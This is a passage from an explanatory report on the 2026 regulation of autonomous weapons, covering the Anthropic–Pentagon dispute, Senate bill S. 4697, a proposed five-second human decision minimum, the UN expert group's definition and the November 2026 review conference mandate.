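NSPM-11 also bears on a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic supplied AI for the Pentagon's classified networks but insisted that people make the final decision to use force, because it considered the technology too unreliable for what its chief executive called "fully autonomous weapons", according to NDTV. This was stricter than the directive, which permits such weapons after review. Anthropic also wanted a ban on mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company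 a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the ruling still stood in mid-November and that a California court had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation. The memorandum favours the government on who sets the limits, because it directs agencies to make sure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which troops depend.

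### A named commander: Senate bill S. 4697

Three days after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697). It would write much of the 2023 directive into law and tighten it. The bill calls for designs that require a designated commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force, while the directive calls for designs that "allow" people to exercise judgement.

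Even this would not clearly require approval of each attack, because the commander may answer for "each engagement or class of engagements". A commander might therefore comply by authorising attacks on all radars in an area. The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. In a large operation, this could be a general who oversees thousands of weapons and never sees a target. Investigators would know whom to hold responsible, but that officer would be poorly positioned to notice that a target had been mislabelled.

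The bill's rule on lost communications is more concrete. An uncrewed weapon that loses contact may not select and engage targets that an authorised operator has not already selected. Under this rule, the Bumblebee that hit the warehouse at Borysivka could still have finished its attack, since its pilot had chosen the building, but the drones sent to search an area near Bakhmut would have had to hold fire. However, the rule lists "general classes" among the things an operator may select beforehand, so a manufacturer could argue that choosing "trucks" before launch is enough. The rule also covers individual targets, and on a strict reading each truck would need its own selection. The drafters could remove the doubt by deleting the reference to classes.

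The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage" targets, while the bill defines it as one that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Because the bill uses "or", a weapon that only identifies targets by itself counts as autonomous, even if an operator takes every shot. But the bill also lists automatic identification among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do, so the same weapon could fall into both classes.

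Two smaller provisions address failures seen in earlier cases. The weapon would have to show operators the quality and sufficiency of its data, which might have alerted them to seven-year-old satellite images. It would also have to record the data behind each target, the weapon's decision logic and the operator's actions, so investigators would not have to rely on anonymous officers to learn how long approvals took.

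The bill went to the Armed Services Committee and will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers and their defence committees (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026), so a reintroduced version would have better prospects in Congress. It would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Five seconds to decide

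Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum, and it would not apply to defences that must react immediately. The group argues that an operator with no time to think merely approves what the system has decided, and that a legal minimum would make human selection of targets the norm and full autonomy the exception.

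Whether five seconds allows a real check depends on what the operator has to find out. The answers below are rough estimates.

| Check | Possible in five seconds? |
|---|---|
| Notice a red cross or a child in a clear picture | Probably, if the operator is already watching |
| Compare the label with a second sensor | Only if the display already shows both side by side |
| Ask another unit whether the aircraft is friendly | No |
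| Find out who is inside a building | No |

In the aircraft survey, people had seven or ten seconds for one partly hidden aircraft, and they had practised. Officers who approved Lavender's targets reportedly spent about 20 seconds, which was enough to check that the target was male. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, without independent evidence. Five more seconds can be useful to an operator who has watched a vehicle for half an hour, but someone who has only just seen it will mostly have to trust the label.

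The rule is harder to apply when there are several targets at once. In the example of the interceptor battery, an operator with 32 targets and two minutes could give five seconds to only 24 of them. If the law let all 32 countdowns run at the same time, the weapon would comply even though the operator had less than a sixth of a second for each target. The law would have to guarantee five seconds of one person's attention per target.

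It would also have to settle whether the weapon fires if the operator does nothing, which determines whether the five seconds are for vetoing the shot or approving it.

The exclusion for urgent defence is necessary because five seconds is at least half the time Phalanx has to destroy a missile. But a lorry at 40 miles an hour covers only about 100 yards in five seconds, and an army attacking lorries could often wait a minute. The five-second minimum is therefore far shorter than such attacks allow. It could even lower standards, because a commander could defend a 20-second approval as four times the legal minimum.

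The proposal might have more effect through the equipment it requires. A weapon needs a working link, a display and a person on duty to give an operator any time, so a drone that searches for targets out of contact would need a waiver for every mission. The group calls jamming the strongest military case for autonomy, and commanders facing it would have good reason to ask for waivers. If waivers were routinely granted, the minimum would apply mainly to weapons that already had an operator.

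## The United Nations talks and the dispute over meaningful human control

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is also the American position in the talks on autonomous weapons that governments have held at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Many other governments want a firmer rule, usually called meaningful human control. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

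### Control over individual attacks

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, when it called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". (The group is named after the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to review new weapons.) It reasoned from two cases that it expected nearly everyone to reject: a machine that used force with no human control, and a person who pressed a fire button whenever a computer prompted them, without understanding what they were attacking. Israeli officers' later accounts of approving Lavender's targets are close to the second case.

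Article 36 wanted operators to have enough information about the target area, to start each attack by a deliberate act, and to answer for the result. This comes close to requiring a human decision on every engagement, but one attack in the legal sense can include several engagements. The American bomb that releases 40 munitions over a group of vehicles could meet the demand if the commander knew what was in the area. A drone that searches for hours would be less likely to meet it, because nobody can know enough about places the drone will reach much later.

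Article 36's later paper *Target profiles* (2020) proposes basing both the definition of these weapons and the rules for them on the "target profile", the pattern of sensor readings that causes a weapon to use force. A target profile therefore serves as both a classification and permission to fire. For a Harpy drone, the profile is a radar signal that matches its library.

### Responding to reasons

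Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, offered a more general theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from work on free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people control an action if the process that produces it is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions to extend this account to machines.

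The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its people, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, the users of a Patriot battery have an overriding reason not to fire at friendly aircraft. The system tracks that reason only if it behaves differently when the aircraft is friendly. The battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 did not, so it failed the condition even though its crew launched the missile. Iron Dome does better in one respect, since it holds fire when a rocket will land in an open field.

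The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. An officer who signs off on a target in 20 seconds without knowing why the software marked that person would not meet the condition, but a commander who knew the error rate and set the cut-off might.

This theory does not require a human decision on every engagement. A weapon could meet both conditions unsupervised, and could fail them even if an operator approved every shot. The theory explains the Tornado well, but it would be difficult to write into a treaty. Drafters would have to decide whose reasons count, because the people involved may have conflicting ones. They would also have to decide how reliably the system must respond to those reasons, because it may respond to one in 99 cases out of 100 and fail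 to respond in the last.

### More control unless states agree otherwise

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, tried to make the standard easier to apply by using a five-level scale that the roboticist Noel Sharkey had proposed.

| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists | Studies and chooses the target |
| 2 | Lists possible targets | Chooses among them |
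| 3 | Picks a target | Must approve it |
| 4 | Picks a target | Has a limited time to veto |
| 5 | Picks a target and attacks | Nothing |

The scheme requires a human decision on every engagement, with control at one of the top two levels, unless states have agreed internationally on an exception for a particular kind of weapon and use. The obvious candidate for an exception is a defence that fires only at incoming projectiles, where a human veto might be enough.

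Ordinary ratification is level three, below the default. Sharkey distrusted it because of automation bias. But the levels describe who does what, not how well they do it. Lavender gave officers a list to choose from, which is nominally level two, but they spent 20 seconds on each name and accepted the software's choice unless the target was a woman, so in practice it was nearer level three.

The default matters a great deal in a forum that works by consensus. If autonomous weapons are lawful until everyone agrees to restrict them, one objecting state can keep them all lawful. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, one objecting state could instead block an exception, including a sensible one for ships' guns. States that build such weapons are therefore unlikely to accept the scheme.

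### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch spent 30 days in formal meetings working on a list of elements for a possible agreement. The group adopted the list, which is not binding, by consensus during the night of 4 to 5 September 2026.

Its definition covers a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that this largely follows the American definition apart from the reference to loss of life. The other notable difference is that it includes the word "identify". Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reported in January that the chair's team had restored the word beside "select and engage", despite worries that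 it would narrow the definition.

The worry is reasonable because the definition joins its three verbs with "and". A weapon that automates only identification therefore falls outside the definition, even if its labels are very unreliable and its crew readily accepts them.

| What happens without a person | Autonomous weapon under the September text? |
|---|---|
| Software identifies objects; a person selects and fires | No |
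| Software identifies and selects; a person approves each attack | No |
| Software chooses the order of attack within one tank formation that planners picked | Probably not |
| Software finds and attacks any tank in an area | Yes |
| Software can do all three, but the crew normally approves each shot | Yes |

The third and fourth rows follow from in den Bosch's reading of "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, he explained that the phrase means a group the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon still meets the definition if the attackers set only a class of targets and the system finds objects within it. This reading rules out the argument that the drone in Zaporizhzhia falls outside the definition because operators had selected the petrol station's tanks as a group.

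The last row follows from the words "is capable of", which he said apply to the whole definition. The group had rejected proposals to define these weapons by their purpose or main function. A Patriot battery therefore counts even when its crew fires it, because it also has an automatic mode. It is less clear whether the definition covers a drone whose maker has switched off automatic attack but could restore it with a software update.

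Lundgren and Wood think the definition is far too broad. A system built to destroy only missiles or drones can still kill people when the debris falls on a town, so it is capable of engaging a target with loss of life. They prefer a simple base definition to which lawmakers add terms for each purpose, such as "anti-personnel" or "defensive". A broad definition does little harm as long as the duties attached to it are ones that states already have, but its breadth would matter much more if a treaty banned every system it covers.

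States had disagreed earlier over the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, records that Brazil, Ireland, Norway, Switzerland and others wanted to drop it in 2025 because the law of war does not classify weapons by lethality and an autonomous weapon can also maim people or destroy objects.

Lavender and the Maven Smart System remain outside the definition because they are decision support. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included an instruction for states to reduce automation bias, but only in connection with autonomous weapons. It did not cover software that only proposes targets, even though automation bias does most harm when a person has to approve what a machine proposes.

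### Control and human judgement

The experts dropped the phrase "meaningful human control" well before they finished. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues note in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that the group had replaced it with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September delegates were referring to "control and human judgment". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event that week with "Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

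The December draft describes what the longer phrase was meant to involve. Such judgement and control was "needed" for the use of these weapons to comply with international law. Under the draft, states should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations, and limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should ensure that the system could not significantly change its own mission without human involvement, for example by learning during the attack. They should also ensure that people could deactivate it in time or that it would neutralise itself.

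Nothing in this list requires a person to approve an engagement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 Robert in den Bosch asked delegations whether "context-appropriate" meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. Most of the December list works this way, as do the limits a ship's crew sets on Phalanx.

The text became weaker in the last days of the talks. On 3 September, in den Bosch removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Switzerland called the result a minimum and warned against weakening it further.

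More cuts followed, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on them. The adopted text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. It no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or international law beyond humanitarian law, and it no longer includes the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

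Losing those four words probably matters most for classification. An engineer can test whether a system labels objects reliably, and an investigator can trace which data produced a label. Some delegations had objected that the words were not agreed legal terms with a shared meaning, and In den Bosch had tried to address this by adding explanations. A state can still require such tests without the words, but if it does not, other states have less in the text to cite.

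Türkiye then stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase. In its interpretation, a weapon may also act autonomously, including to protect itself, within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier. The loss of the Tornado shows why the allowance for self-protection matters.

### The Red Cross proposal

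The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and limit, bans those that target people, and restricts the rest. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed adding to the draft a ban on systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". That wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The proposed ban also covers any weapon whose target profile represents people in some other way.

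The ICRC's main reason is that such a weapon would risk attacking civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers in almost any realistic battle it can imagine. It also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire these weapons. The UN human rights office gave a similar warning about armed groups and criminals before the November conference, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

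For the weapons that remain, the ICRC would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers before returning to civilian use. A sensor would detect the same bus in both cases. A tank remains a military object, so a classification made before launch is more likely to still be sufficient at the moment of the attack. The fuel tank that may supply either an army or local motorists poses the same problem as the bus, and the ICRC's rule would prohibit these weapons from attacking fuel tanks at all.

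The rule makes classification a more reliable basis for deciding to respond, but not a sufficient one, because a tank's crew may surrender and a military radar may stand beside a hospital. The ICRC describes the risk for such objects only as significantly lower.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues against blanket bans on autonomous weapons. It holds that the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians limits when and where forces may use these weapons, but cannot justify banning existing or near-future ones outright. For example, a weapon that attacks people in a trench far from any village might satisfy the duty. The ICRC can accept much of this because it presents its bans as additions to existing law, based on ethics and the risk of misuse as well as on distinction. The main disagreement is whether a few lawful uses are worth keeping if they make unlawful ones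 more likely.

### American, Russian, Chinese and British positions

The United States opposes any fixed standard of control. In March 2026 its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The United States argues that the law already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precaution, and that people remain accountable. It also argues in Geneva, as it does at home, that weapons and missions vary too much for a single rule.

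The point about variety is sound, but Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions would also address it. "Good faith" is a weak test of whether control worked. The captain of the Vincennes and the crew that shot down the Tornado appear to have acted in good faith, yet in each case the classification was wrong. The Lieber Institute's writers themselves doubt that the flexible standard would survive a long war with heavy use of AI, and suggest adding minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions.

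Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it told the preparatory meeting in September that human control is important but that each state should decide its forms and methods. But if each state defines control for itself, no state can show that another has failed to exercise it.

China speaks of meaningful human control more readily than the United States does and says it would support a binding treaty once conditions are mature. But its proposed ban is very narrow, because China calls a weapon unacceptable only if it has all five traits set out in a 2022 Chinese paper. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) lists them: the weapon is lethal, nobody can intervene while it operates, nobody can terminate it, its effects are indiscriminate, and it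 evolves beyond human control.

A manufacturer could therefore avoid the ban by adding an off switch or by using software that does not learn after launch. Any weapon with all five traits would be unlawful anyway, since the law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so the ban would add almost nothing. China's second category, weapons that need "appropriate" human involvement, could add something if states agreed on what "appropriate" meant.

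Britain long avoided the issue by defining "autonomous" narrowly. In 2017 its defence ministry reserved the term for systems that can understand higher-level intent, and could then say it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood report that a 2022 document softened the definition. Britain is now reportedly reviewing whether humans must choose targets. "Choose" is as ambiguous as "select" was in Britain's 2018 statement on guns like Phalanx, and a requirement that humans choose targets would permit the Harpy only under the looser meaning.

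The proposals have different effects on the weapons and software described earlier:

| | September definition | Red Cross proposal | China's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx firing at missiles | Covered | Allowed | Not banned; the crew can stop it |
| Harpy drone | Covered | Allowed if users can predict and limit its effects | Not banned; it does not evolve |
| Ten drones near Bakhmut, as their maker described them | Covered | Banned; they attacked people | Not banned unless they evolved |
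| Drone sent to the petrol station | Covered | Forbidden; a fuel tank is not military by nature | Not banned unless it evolved |
| Lavender | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

"Covered" in the first column means only that the September elements apply to the weapon. They forbid a covered weapon only when it cannot comply with existing law.

### Is "meaningful" too vague?

Many critics say that "meaningful" cannot govern anything because nobody knows what it excludes. According to Lundgren and Wood, Heather Roff, a scholar who had worked on the idea with Article 36, called it a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate. An officer ordered to "keep meaningful control" cannot tell from those words whether switching on a drone with a two-hour search time is allowed.

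Supporters can answer that the law of war already relies on many such words. Commanders must judge whether harm is "excessive" and whether a precaution is "feasible", and military lawyers have worked out what those terms mean through manuals and cases. The comparison only partly works, because "meaningful" has no standard like the one for "excessive", which requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage.

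The better reply is to divide the standard into parts that people can check. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) names one, the user's functional understanding of the weapon. An army could test this by showing operators 20 situations and asking what the weapon would do in each. An operator who is right about 19 understands it much better than one who is right about 11, however "meaningful" is defined. Limits on area, duration and type of target are even easier to check. Once a treaty lists such requirements, the word "meaningful" hardly matters, which is why the September cuts were a greater loss to its supporters than the word itself. "Appropriate" has the same weakness without such a list.

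Hepworth and colleagues object for a different reason. They think "control" suggests a person steering each machine, which becomes impossible when one soldier is responsible for many. They propose "meaningful human command", modelled on how many Western armies lead people. In this style of command, a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the order. But this relies on subordinates understanding the purpose well enough to notice when an order no longer serves it. A lieutenant sent to destroy a lorry would normally stop if children climbed onto it. Hepworth and colleagues accept that several principles of this style apply to machines only in some contexts.

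### The conference of November 2026

The experts' text went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 of the Convention's members, a majority. Austria had warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject would solve nothing. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, whose term ends this year, wanted negotiations to begin in 2026.

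Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a treaty to prohibit or restrict these weapons. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Diplomats told the Greek news site InfoCom that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the conference to cancel some formal sessions. Those disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the Convention's existing protocols.

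The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, following hours of argument over a few words, the most important being "negotiate". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told the broadcaster RTS that some delegations refused to have that word in the mandate, according to Yeni Şafak. They accepted "develop" instead, though the Associated Press, in Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), gives the word as "elaborate".

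The mandate gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Thöni said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. A state can take part without accepting that the result will bind it. Because the Convention works by consensus, a state that opposes binding rules can still block them in 2028.

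Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to A News. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Both the praise and the criticism are fair, because the experts had never before had a mandate to develop an instrument, but the states most likely to use these weapons gave up very little to get the agreement. On 3 December the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog published a new call for the anti-personnel ban.

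Some observers and former officers now want governments to prepare for a process outside the Convention. Governments have done this before, concluding separate treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after they could not get strong enough rules inside the Convention. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee called for negotiations, up from 156 the year before, so there may be enough votes for such a treaty. Russia says that discussing the subject outside the Convention would be counterproductive.

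A separate treaty would not need consensus, so its members could adopt the ICRC's bans and perhaps a rule that humans decide by default. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither of the earlier treaties. The United States and Russia voted against even the General Assembly's 2025 resolution, and China abstained. Campaigners reply that the landmine treaty also discouraged states that never signed it from using or selling mines. That effect took years, and mines had been in use for generations before the ban, whereas armies are still deciding how far to rely on autonomous weapons.
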